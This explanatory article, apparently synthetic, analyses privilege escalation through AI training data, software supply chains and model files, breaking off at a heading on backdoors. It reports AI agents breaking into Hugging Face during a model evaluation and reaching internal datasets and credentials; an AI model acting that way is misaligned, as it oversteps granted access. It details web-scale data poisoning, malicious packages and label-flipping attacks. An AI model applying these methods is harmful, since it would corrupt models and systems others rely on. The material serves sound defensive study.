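# Privilege escalation across the data, inference and decision layers of AI systems

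## Privilege, escalation and the three layers of an AI system

Privilege escalation is an attack on a computer system in which a person or program gains rights, or the effect of such rights, beyond those the system's owner granted. For example, an ordinary user might gain an administrator's powers. An AI system turns data into a model, the model turns new cases into outputs, and rules, people or other software turn the outputs into actions, such as refusing a loan or running a command. Many people can add to the data, sometimes anyone who can publish a web page, but very few are allowed to take the actions. If people can influence the actions by adding data, the permissions on those actions protect less than they seem to.

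A privilege is a right to perform a security-relevant action, such as changing a file or approving a payment. According to the glossary entry *privilege* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an authority defines these rights and sets them out in policy or rules. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines two related terms. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and which it can therefore hold accountable. A permission is a particular form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to write to it.

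According to NIST's entry *least privilege*, the principle of least privilege is that a system should restrict users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. For example, a backup program needs to read files but not to install software. A trust boundary is where data or a request passes from a part of the system that one principal controls into a part that acts with someone else's rights. The system needs to check whatever crosses that boundary.

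Escalation across such a boundary can be vertical or horizontal. An online bank customer who gains access to the site administrator's functions has escalated vertically, to a higher level of rights. If the same customer gets into another customer's account, the escalation is horizontal, because the customer has gained another user's rights at the same level.

Some privilege escalation attacks change no permissions. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file, which it updated, but ordinary users did not. A user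 who named the billing file as the destination for debugging output could therefore make the compiler overwrite the bills. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses its own legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The episode convinced Hardy that computers need capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each prove a right to one named object, so that a program can act on a request with the requester's authority instead of its own.

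### A conventional case: Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel, is an ordinary example of vertical escalation. The kernel is the core of the operating system and enforces file permissions. The CERT Coordination Center explains the mechanism in *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026). Linux keeps copies of files in memory and serves later reads from them. The flaw let any local user alter a few bytes in the memory copy of any file they had permission to read. Some readable files are programs that Linux runs as root, the all-powerful administrator account, no matter who starts them. An attacker could alter the copy of one of these programs, then start it to execute instructions as root. The file on disk never changed, so a check that compared it with a known fingerprint would find nothing wrong.

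The Copy Fail vulnerability came from an attempt to make the Linux kernel's cryptographic code more efficient. Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* traces it to a 2017 change, after which the code used the same area of memory for input and output instead of keeping them strictly apart. The fix separated them again. NVD's *CVE-2026-31431 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability catalogue, adds that sharing the area had brought no benefit, since input and output came from different regions of memory anyway.

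The flaw broke the boundary between memory that a user may write and the kernel's copies of files that the user may only read, so permission to read became, in effect, permission to write. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026), classifies it as "Incorrect Resource Transfer Between Spheres", a class of weakness that lets resources or privileges pass improperly from one security domain to another. The boundary between ordinary users and root worked as designed. Linux gave root's rights to a program that the administrator had marked to receive them, but the program's contents were no longer the ones the administrator had approved. According to the CERT Coordination Center, an attacker inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, could not use the flaw directly to break out into the host.

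So the attacker got root's powers by changing the contents of a trusted program, because the system's own rules gave that program those powers. A machine-learning model can be attacked the same way, because its contents come from data, and outsiders may supply much of that data.

### Training and inference

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. In training, an algorithm goes through a set of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. In supervised learning, each example has a label giving the right answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on such systems, separates this training stage from a deployment stage, in which the finished model is run on new cases that have no labels. Running a trained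 model on a new case to get an output is called inference, and it normally does not change the weights.

Vassilev and colleagues also separate predictive AI, which assigns a class or a number to each case, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The large language models behind chatbots are generative, and developers train them in several rounds. The first is pre-training on an enormous collection of text, and the later rounds are called post-training. One form of post-training is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Another has people or automated systems compare several answers, and trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Each round uses its own data, and a different set of people may be able to write to that data. A company that downloads a pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on its own carefully kept records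 still inherits whatever went into pre-training.

Many deployed systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and places the relevant passages alongside the question before the model answers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a training set shapes the weights once, and the version used in that training run then stays fixed, while operators can update a retrieval store at any time, independently of the model, and often do so continuously. An altered document can therefore affect the next query, whereas an altered training example has no effect until somebody trains on it.

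Cesarano and Monperrus also point out that an engineer can read a script or a configuration file and work out what it will do, but cannot tell how a model will behave just by inspecting its checkpoint, the saved file of its weights. This difference affects how visible a change is. Tymshare's staff could have opened the billing file and seen debugging output in it, whereas weights that have absorbed bad data look like any other weights.

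### The layers and their notation

The parts of an AI system fall into three layers according to the rights people hold over them. The data layer contains training data, labels, feedback records and the documents in retrieval stores, along with the software that collects and stores them. The inference layer is the trained model and the software that runs it. The decision layer consists of the rules, people and software agents (models with tools they can use to act) that turn the model's outputs into actions. Training uses the data layer to produce the model in the inference layer. The training process has permission to produce new weights, but the people who supply its data may not.

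Other authors divide the system differently. Cesarano and Monperrus use four layers: data acquisition, training, inference, and shared infrastructure such as logging and monitoring. They map software dependencies, and training needs its own layer for that purpose. The 48 open-source projects in their reference system depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 other packages. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories sort threats by component into learned models, specialised data, software infrastructure, run-time environments and hardware. Neither scheme treats the decision separately, although Smith and Ingram insist that the AI is only one component of a larger system. Tracing an attacker's influence to an action needs a separate decision layer, because the person who is allowed to change a payment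 rule is often not the person who is allowed to change a model.

Three equations describe the path:

θ = A(D)

y = f(θ, x, c)

a = π(y)

The training procedure A turns the data D into weights θ. The model f combines those weights with an input x and any retrieved context c, and gives an output y. The decision rule π turns the output into an action a.

A hypothetical bank illustrates the symbols. It uses a predictive model to score every outgoing payment for fraud. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, software automatically holds the payment until an analyst has looked at it; otherwise the money goes out. The bank periodically retrains the model on past payments, using labels from its own analysts and an outside supplier.

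| Symbol | In the bank | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Past payments with labels, "fraud" or "legitimate" | The supplier and the analysts; customers, indirectly, by making payments and disputing them |
| A | The training software | The bank's engineers, and the maintainers of the packages it imports |
| θ | The weights of the scoring model | The model team, by running A |
| x | A new payment | The customer who sends it |
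| c | Stored notes on the payee | Staff who keep the notes |
| π | Hold if y > τ, otherwise release | The managers of the fraud department |
| a | Hold or release | The screening software; an analyst, after review |

The supplier may write to D but has no permission to edit θ, move τ or release a payment. Suppose it changes some labels, so that D becomes D′. At the next retraining, the bank's own software computes θ′ = A(D′). A payment x that used to score y now scores y′ = f(θ′, x, c), and the bank takes the action π(y′). The supplier directly changed only D, and the bank's legitimate processes carried the effect through to the action.

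Altering the training records may not change the bank's decision. The bank may discard the altered records before it trains, or the new weights may give the payment almost the same score. Even a large shift in the score does not change the decision if y and y′ are both above τ or both below it. An attacker who wants a fraudulent payment released needs y > τ and y′ ≤ τ for that payment.

The attacker capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list for predictive systems can also be described in this notation. An attacker with training data control can write to D, and Vassilev and colleagues treat separately the attacker who can insert examples but cannot choose their labels. An attacker with model control can change θ directly, and one with testing data control can change x. Source code control allows changes to A, for instance through a third-party library. With query access, the attacker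 can only submit inputs and observe y. Some attacks combine these capabilities. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, so an attacker who plants one through the data must also put that feature into x later. At the bank, this second requirement is easy to meet because any customer can send a payment.

The path can also loop. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how logs, user ratings and outcomes flow from running systems back into their training data. When one of the bank's analysts clears a held payment, the verdict becomes a label in the next D, so the action a helps shape the next θ.

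### Influence without a permission

Calling the supplier's manoeuvre privilege escalation extends the usual meaning of the term. An attacker who escalates privileges in the ordinary way gains new access, such as root's powers in Copy Fail or the use of another customer's account. The supplier may gain no account or permission, in which case the bank's access lists would not change. But it does gain influence over an action that it has no right to take.

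Smith and Ingram count privilege escalation among attackers' traditional aims, along with unauthorized access, movement through a network and data theft. They distinguish these from a newer aim, manipulating an AI system's outputs to slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or degrade its accuracy. The distinction is useful because someone who slows the fraud model until payments pile up has committed sabotage without exercising anyone else's rights. However, Smith and Ingram also cite 2022 work by Mauri and Damiani that applied Microsoft's STRIDE scheme to the AI life cycle, and STRIDE includes "elevation of privilege" among its six kinds of threat.

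Hardy's compiler is the better precedent for the wider sense. The user at Tymshare never obtained permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler overwrote it using its own rights. The bank's training job similarly reads what an outsider supplies and uses its own rights to write to something the outsider may not touch. However, the compiler's user named the exact file to overwrite, while a person who writes to D contributes some examples among many and cannot dictate the resulting weights. That uncertainty matters for any claim that this route is easier than conventional escalation.

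The wider sense also needs a limit, because otherwise it would include every honest customer. Ordinary payments also enter D and slightly shift θ, which affects how the bank treats other people's money. The bank trains on them for that reason. Influence amounts to escalation when someone uses it to bring about an action that the bank's policy reserves for others. A supplier who mislabels records so that an accomplice's payments go through meets this test, since only the fraud department may decide to let a suspicious payment pass. If the same supplier labelled records carelessly, the same payments might go through and the bank would lose as much money, but this would not be escalation, because nobody would have used the data to exercise a right they lacked.

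## How attackers gain write access to data, software and model files

The label supplier in the bank example already had permission to write to the data. Most attackers have to obtain access first, and how they obtain it largely determines what they can change. An attacker may be able to add data, modify existing data, replace a model file, run code in the pipeline, or use a credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity). The table compares these five kinds of access, using the symbols introduced earlier: data D, training procedure A, weights θ, stored context c, decision rule π and the bank's threshold τ.

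| Access | What the attacker can change directly | What stays out of direct reach | At the hypothetical bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding data | New records in D, new documents in c | Existing records; A, θ and π | A customer makes payments and disputes some of them |
| Modifying data | Existing records, labels and documents in D or c | A, θ and π | The supplier rewrites old labels |
| Replacing a model file | θ, all at once; with some file formats, also code that runs when software loads the file | D and π, unless the file contains code | Someone with write access to the model store swaps the scoring model |
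| Running code in the pipeline | Whatever the running process may write, often D, A and θ | Systems on which the process has no rights | The maintainer of an imported package adds instructions to it |
| Holding a credential | Whatever the credential's owner may change, which can include π | Anything the owner may not change | A thief logs in as a fraud manager and raises τ |

An attacker who can only add data has the weakest position, because legitimate examples on the same subject push the model's weights in the opposite direction. An attacker who can modify data can also relabel or delete those examples. One who can change the software that collects the data may not need to touch any records. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that editing a routing rule or a retry policy can alter what goes into a training set while the sources and the training code stay the same.

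An attacker with a stolen credential may not need to attack the model. For example, a thief can use someone else's account to raise the threshold τ so that the system releases suspicious payments. Attackers also move from one kind of access to another, because code running in a pipeline can often read the pipeline's credentials.

### Web pages as a way into training data

Developers collect much of the training data for large models from public websites, so anyone who can put text or images on a website can try to add to it without breaking into anything. Early researchers on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set, and studied the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could be sure of getting material into a particular dataset, and described two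 methods, split-view poisoning and frontrunning.

Split-view poisoning exploits the way maintainers distribute large image collections. Storage costs, privacy and copyright often prevent them from sharing the images themselves, so they publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. A user who does this a year later may receive different images from the ones the maintainer saw. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can register it and choose what later users download from those addresses.

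To see how much of this material was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was offering it. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Older datasets were easier to attack because more of their domains had expired. The buyer of a domain could change only the images, since the captions were fixed in the published list.

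In the table's terms, this attacker modifies data that other people have already inspected, without changing the dataset's own files. The maintainers had assumed, without any guarantee, that the content at an address would stay the same.

Frontrunning is an attack on training data taken from sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers reverse vandalism within minutes on average, so a false edit made at a random time would rarely reach a training set. But developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot software went through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore edit an article shortly before the software reached it, and the snapshot would keep the edit even after volunteers reversed it.

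These results describe datasets from 2022 and 2023, and some of the weaknesses have since been fixed. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks. They publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and the downloading software can reject an image whose fingerprint differs. However, this check also rejects images that a site has merely resized. For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues proposed collecting articles in random order, or holding back new edits long enough for moderators to see them.

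Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of text for training language models, while 97% of the collection comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could add text to those ordinary pages through their comment sections. Their hypothetical attacker uses software to post comments automatically, as propagandists already do on social media, and does not know which pages a developer will collect.

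A comment on a web page is still a long way from a training set. Graf and colleagues therefore devised HALFLIFE, a method that splits the journey into stages and estimates the chance of passing each one:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first factor is the chance that an attacker can put text on a page. The second is the chance that the text remains after a crawler saves the page and other software reduces it to plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters developers use to discard junk. Site owners control the first, and crawler operators and model developers control the others, so the attacker cannot guarantee success.

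Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive for comment systems. They replaced real comments in the saved pages with test comments averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering software behind Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites, but they did post comments on their own local copies of WordPress, the most common platform in the sample, to confirm that a crawler would pick them up.

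| Stage | Measurement | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Injectable | Pages with comments | 3.4% |
| Captured | Injected comments that remain in the plain text | 71.9% |
| Filter: simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | Pages that pass | 28.8% |
| Filter: English | Pages that pass | 40.4% |
| Filter: quality score | Pages that pass | 47.1% |
| All stages together | Sampled pages that end up in the corpus with the injected text | 0.13% |

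The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them. Pages with their original comments passed at 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing those comments with hostile ones. The filters score a whole page, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had failed, did not significantly increase survival.

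An attacker who wants n documents in the finished corpus has to try n/p pages, where p is the chance of inclusion. In 2025, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents. Getting that many into the corpus at p = 0.13% would take roughly 190,000 attempts, but most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Automated software could easily do this. However, the sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and an attacker guessing which pages the next crawl will visit would need more attempts.

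The 3.4% probably overstates the attacker's chances, because it includes pages where a stranger cannot post. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or about 23%, had forms that accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could post only on that share of pages, and comments there survived equally well, the overall chance would drop to about 0.03% and 250 documents would take some 800,000 attempts. That is still within Graf and colleagues' range of 100,000 to one million. Some sites also block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show.

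Graf and colleagues argue that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia, because their 0.13% exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished corpus. It also assumes that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section. The absolute number of documents matters more for a backdoor, and the case for feasibility is stronger by that measure.

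Advertising failed as another way to put text on other people's pages where text-collecting software could read it. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because 93% of the slots were empty placeholders that only a browser would fill. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared inside sealed frames that the software cannot read, and none of the text outside those frames came from an advertiser.

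Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled text into cleaner prose before training on it. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, false claims that one product was better than another survived the rewriting in 65.3% of documents. Trigger strings survived in 6.7%, and garbled text in 1.2%. Rewriting therefore removes odd-looking poison much better than it removes false claims written in ordinary sentences.

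These figures all come from one public filtering pipeline, and the large laboratories do not publish theirs. An attacker may have better odds in a language with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the text. Attackers can also test hostile text in advance more easily when developers publish their data sources and filters.

### False material already in the archives

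Some website owners already serve crawlers false or meaningless material to protest against AI companies or waste their resources. They can forward crawlers to Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, or use tarpits such as Nepenthes and Iocaine, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced where such material went.

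Zhang and colleagues used Reddit discussions to assemble 173 candidate web addresses and kept eight that people had disclosed as serving generated content. They then downloaded and checked every page that Common Crawl had archived from those addresses. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl had captured generated content 704 times, from three of the eight addresses. These captures contained 564 distinct documents: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five addresses had contributed nothing because, for example, one site blocked AI crawlers and another returned only messages that the crawler was sending too many requests.

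Archived pages may not reach a training set, so Zhang and colleagues also searched FineWeb, a released collection of training text filtered from Common Crawl. They scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents that came from two 2025 crawls, which had captured 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze. They found one maze page, and its timestamp matched the archived capture to the second. One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% they had predicted by running archived maze pages through their own reconstruction of FineWeb's filters.

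That page is the strongest evidence that the route works outside a simulation, because somebody put false text on a website and it ended up in a training corpus. But it is only one page of incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the material, so they don't know whether it has an effect, and the tools' developers ran all three sites that Common Crawl had captured. A tarpit also isn't privilege escalation, since its operator only wants to waste a crawler's time.

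Filters for training data can miss defective code. Three annotators checked 164 code samples from the Poison Fountain service and found that 66.5% had defects such as broken logic or calls to functions that do not exist. The filters of StarCoder2, a published pipeline for code, passed 93.6% of the service's code, close to the 95.0% they passed of ordinary source code from GitHub. They check whether code is well formed, not whether it works. An attacker would still have to upload the code to public repositories, because StarCoder2 collects code from there and not from web pages.

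Zhang and colleagues found that 0.1% of Poison Fountain's prose survived the DCLM-baseline filters, 13.0% survived FineWeb's and 50.8% survived those of C4, an older corpus. Most removals came from a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removes genuine technical documentation even more often. Text from the tarpits they ran or reproduced themselves survived less often, at 0% to 6.7%. Format also had a large effect. In a rebuilt version of the blogger's tarpit, removing the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs cut survival under FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%, although the text was just as meaningless as before.

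Zhang and colleagues also ran three sets of poisoned examples from published attacks through the pipelines, along with their clean originals. The poisoned and clean versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. The low survival rates in both studies do hinder attackers, but they mostly reflect how much web text the filters discard anyway. Developers may rely on these filters for security, but they were built to judge style.

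### Packages and build systems

AI developers also import outside software, which runs with the permissions of the program that imports it. The maintainer of a small package can therefore run code inside a training job they don't know about. This arrangement is normal, but it depends on the package being the one its users think it is.

In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package named torchtriton to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, relied on a different package with the same name, which its developers kept in their own index for test versions. According to Smith and Ingram, the standard installer gave PyPI priority when a user told it to search both indexes, so it could fetch the attacker's version. That version copied usernames, network addresses and files from the user's home directory.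 It also copied environment variables, which are settings that a program can read from its surroundings and in which developers often keep credentials.

A project's build system is the set of machines and scripts that automatically test its source code, turn it into a release and publish it. According to Smith and Ingram, Khan and Stawinski reported in 2024 that configuration mistakes in the build system of TensorFlow, another major machine-learning library, would have let an attacker take over build machines, create malicious releases and steal an access token. This would have been worse than the torchtriton attack, which did not require breaking into PyTorch, because the malicious releases would have been official TensorFlow releases. Smith and Ingram do not report that anyone exploited the weakness, and they add that TensorFlow's developers have since addressed many of the problems.

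In March 2026 attackers published malicious releases under the name of LiteLLM, a software package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. *When security scanners become the weapon*, an advisory from the security company Integrity360, calls such a gateway a "credential aggregator by design" because it holds the keys to all the model services its owner uses. The advisory puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month and lists several agent-building frameworks that depend on it. The number of users is certainly much smaller, because build systems download the same package repeatedly.

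The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran to check the software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give their understanding of what followed. The build system did not pin Trivy to an exact version, so it ran a copy that attackers had compromised. All the build steps shared one environment, and the compromised scanner could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which were stored there as environment variables. A scanner does not need publishing credentials, so this arrangement broke the principle of least privilege.

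With those credentials, the attackers published two releases of their own to PyPI on 24 March. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they seem to have bypassed the company's build process and uploaded directly. PyPI quarantined the releases after about 40 minutes. The project's public source code never changed, so, as with Copy Fail, a developer who inspected it would not have seen the code that ran.

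The releases contained malware that activated automatically, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026). It searched the victim's machine for credentials and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. People could receive the malware by installing LiteLLM without specifying a version, or by using another package that installed LiteLLM for them. Customers who ran the company's official container image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were not affected because the image pinned its packages to specific versions.

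The attackers took over one package, used it to steal the publishing credentials for a second, and used the second to collect credentials from many organisations. They could then do whatever each credential's rights allowed. The left-hand column of this table lists what the malware looked for, and the other columns give typical uses.

| Credential | What it typically opens | What its holder could change in an AI system |
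|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider keys | Storage and computing accounts | Training data and checkpoints in cloud storage (D, θ) |
| Database passwords | Business records | Labels, feedback and documents for retrieval (D, c) |
| Kubernetes tokens | Software that starts and manages programs across many machines | Which model runs, and the settings it runs with (θ, sometimes π) |
| SSH keys | Remote logins to servers | Training scripts and decision software (A, π) |
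| Keys in environment variables | Outside services, including model providers and package indexes | Requests in the victim's name; the victim's own software releases |

Suppose an engineer at the bank had installed one of these releases on the machine that retrains the fraud model. The training job needs a cloud key that can read past payments and save new weights. Whoever stole that key could save their own weights, a far more direct attack than adding bad labels to the data and hoping the next model learned from them. If the key also gave access to the screening software's settings, the thief could raise τ without changing the model. A key that could only read one dataset and write to one test folder would have given the thief much less access.

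The case also shows how hard it is to separate attacks on AI from attacks on software. The LiteLLM attackers used conventional methods and, according to Integrity360, wanted money. LiteLLM reported malware that stole credentials but no altered datasets or models, though it could hardly know what a thief later did inside its users' systems. The attackers did get code into software that AI developers install, and that code looked for the credentials needed to change the rest of the system.

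### Model repositories

Developers also download finished models, often from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. A model file ought to contain only numbers, but some formats, such as Python's general-purpose Pickle format, can also carry code that runs when a program opens the file. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited Pickle, and Smith and Ingram report that others were still turning up in early 2025, despite new protections. An attacker who seems to be offering only θ can therefore run code with the rights of whoever loads the file, which can include platforms that run models for many customers.

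Up-to-date software does not always remove the danger. Smith and Ingram describe how Keras, a library for building models, added a safe mode to stop model files from running hidden code. But to keep old models working, Keras still accepted files in older formats without that protection. An attacker could therefore get around safe mode by making a file look old.

Anyone can upload a model, so the attacker's main difficulty is persuading people to choose it. One way is to borrow a trusted name, as a fake repository did in May 2026 when it claimed to offer OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its download count is not a useful estimate of the number of victims, because it was probably inflated, which automated requests can do, and even a genuine download does not mean that anyone opened the file. An inflated count also helps the attacker, because developers may take popularity as a sign that others have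 already checked the model.

An attacker with write access to the platform itself could change files under their real names, without needing a false one. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face during what OpenAI (2026) acknowledged was an evaluation of its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets it hosts and was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

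### How much outside software an AI system contains

People who had never chosen LiteLLM received its malicious releases because other packages they used depended on it. Such indirect dependencies are very common. Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, measured how common they are in a reference system of 48 open-source projects. To choose the projects, they listed the functions an AI system needs, such as storing documents for retrieval or managing training runs, and used a language model to suggest projects for each. They kept only projects they could confirm from a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, were used in production.

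The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and name 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the full set of 11,508 packages adds 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. For every line in the projects an operator deliberately chose, the dependencies add nearly four more. Shared infrastructure accounts for 51 million of the projects' 82.6 million lines, and a compromise there can reach data collection, training and inference.

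Nobody can read all the code in 11,508 packages. The maintainers of any of these packages, or a thief with their credentials, might be able to run code inside an AI system, so a company can be exposed to an incident in a package it has never heard of. When a package turns out to be malicious, an operator without an inventory may not know whether they have it.

The number of packages a system depends on does not measure the probability of an attack. Most packages never become malicious, and a system with 11,508 carefully maintained packages may be safer than one with 50 abandoned ones. Lines of code are an even weaker guide, because much of the code in a large package never runs in a given system, while a few lines added to a tiny package can steal every credential within reach. The package count also doesn't distinguish a package that runs with access to the training data from one that only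 formats dates in an isolated test, although this difference affects the damage an attacker can do more than the total does.

The total of 11,508 packages covers 48 projects, more than any operator is likely to run, so it probably overstates the number in a typical AI system. In other respects the total is too low, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not follow indirect dependencies for projects written in C and C++, which are common in performance-critical software. They also left out components needed only at runtime, such as graphics processor drivers, and did not count external datasets or model files.

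A list of the packages that a program imports may also omit the tools used to build it. The attackers reached LiteLLM through a scanner in its build system, so an operator who had checked every package on LiteLLM's list would have missed the way they got in.

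## How poisoned data or altered weights change a model

An attacker who can write only to training data has to change a model's weights indirectly, by choosing data that will lead the developer's own training software to produce weights that suit the attacker. Someone who can write to the checkpoint can change the weights directly, but few outsiders have that access.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

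Training is an optimisation problem, in which software looks for the weights θ that give the smallest loss L on the data. Poisoning puts a second problem around it. If D is the clean data and P is the set of records an attacker adds, the two problems are:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

P* = the P that maximises G(θ*(P))

D ∪ P combines both sets of records, and G measures how well a model serves the attacker. The developer solves the first problem by training as usual. The attacker solves the second, within limits on how many records they can add and what those records can contain. The attacker's problem is harder because each candidate P leads to a different model, and the only exact way to judge a candidate is to work out what training with it would produce. If the attacker changes existing labels instead of adding records, the altered dataset D′ replaces D ∪ P.

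The choice of G determines the kind of attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses one such formulation for two aims. The best P makes the model worse in general if G is its error on a representative sample of ordinary cases, or wrong about a few chosen cases if G is its error on those.

To see how changed labels move a model's boundary, suppose the bank's fraud model looked only at the amount and was trained on eight past payments. The legitimate payments were for 1, 2, 3 and 4 thousand dollars, and the fraudulent ones were for 8, 9, 10 and 11 thousand. Training averages the amounts under each label and puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. The bank holds any payment above it.

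| Labels in the data | Average "legitimate" | Average "fraud" | Boundary | A payment of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 2.5 | 9.5 | 6 | Held |
| 8 relabelled "legitimate" | 3.6 | 10 | 6.8 | Held |
| 10 and 11 relabelled "legitimate" | 5.17 | 8.5 | 6.83 | Held |
| 8 and 9 relabelled "legitimate" | 4.5 | 10.5 | 7.5 | Released |

The label supplier wants the bank to release a payment of $7,000 and can change two labels. No single change is enough. Relabelling the two largest frauds also fails, because it lowers the average of the remaining frauds, which pulls the boundary back. Relabelling the two smallest frauds works. The attacker's part of the problem is to pick that pair from the six possible pairs.

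The supplier controls the model indirectly. The model still holds payments of $8,000 and $9,000, although they are now labeled legitimate in the data. It releases a payment of $7,000, an amount that does not appear in the data.

The two relabelled payments are a quarter of this dataset. If the bank had ten payments of each amount and the supplier relabelled one of the 8s and one of the 9s, the boundary would move only from 6 to about 6.17, and the bank would still hold the payment.

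### What a small amount of poison does to a real classifier

Most classifiers use many features of each case. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total θ·x into a probability:

m(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Let y be 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a legitimate one. Developers usually add a penalty λ‖θ‖², which discourages large weights. Training then has exactly one best solution, the weights that satisfy

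Σ (m(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ + 2λθ = 0

where the sum covers every record, clean or poisoned. Each record pulls on the weights in proportion to the model's error on it, m(xᵢ) − yᵢ. A record that the model already gets right pulls very little, whereas a mislabelled one pulls hard. The final weights are the point where all the pulls and the penalty balance.

Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, replaced the inner training problem with this equation, which leaves the attacker with a single problem to solve. They tested the attacks on eight public datasets, adding poisoned records equal to 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training set. They fixed the labels of these records in advance and let an optimiser choose the features that would most increase the model's loss on clean training data. The table gives the average fall in accuracy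 on separate test data for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Task | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | Recognise spam | 26.0 points | 26.7 points |
| Banknote | Recognise counterfeit notes | 13.2 points | 28.7 points |
| Biopsy | Diagnose breast cancer | 1.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Smarket | Predict whether the S&P 500 rises | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

For Spambase, 5% means about 69 invented emails alongside some 1,380 real ones. Smarket lost almost no accuracy because its clean model was right only 51.2% of the time to begin with. Most of the attacks took less than a second to compute on a single machine, but those on Spambase took 8 to 68 seconds.

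Costa and colleagues made assumptions that favour the attacker, who knows the whole training set and the training method and can give each feature any value within its range, including combinations that no real email could have. However, they could not show that their attacks were the strongest possible, so a better optimiser might do more damage.

Accuracy also misses some of the effect. On Spambase, it stopped falling after the first 5% of poison, but the model's loss on clean data kept rising, from about 908 to 998. The model's probabilities were still shifting without crossing the cut-off between spam and legitimate mail. At the bank, such a shift could change decisions as soon as somebody moved the cut-off τ.

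### General degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

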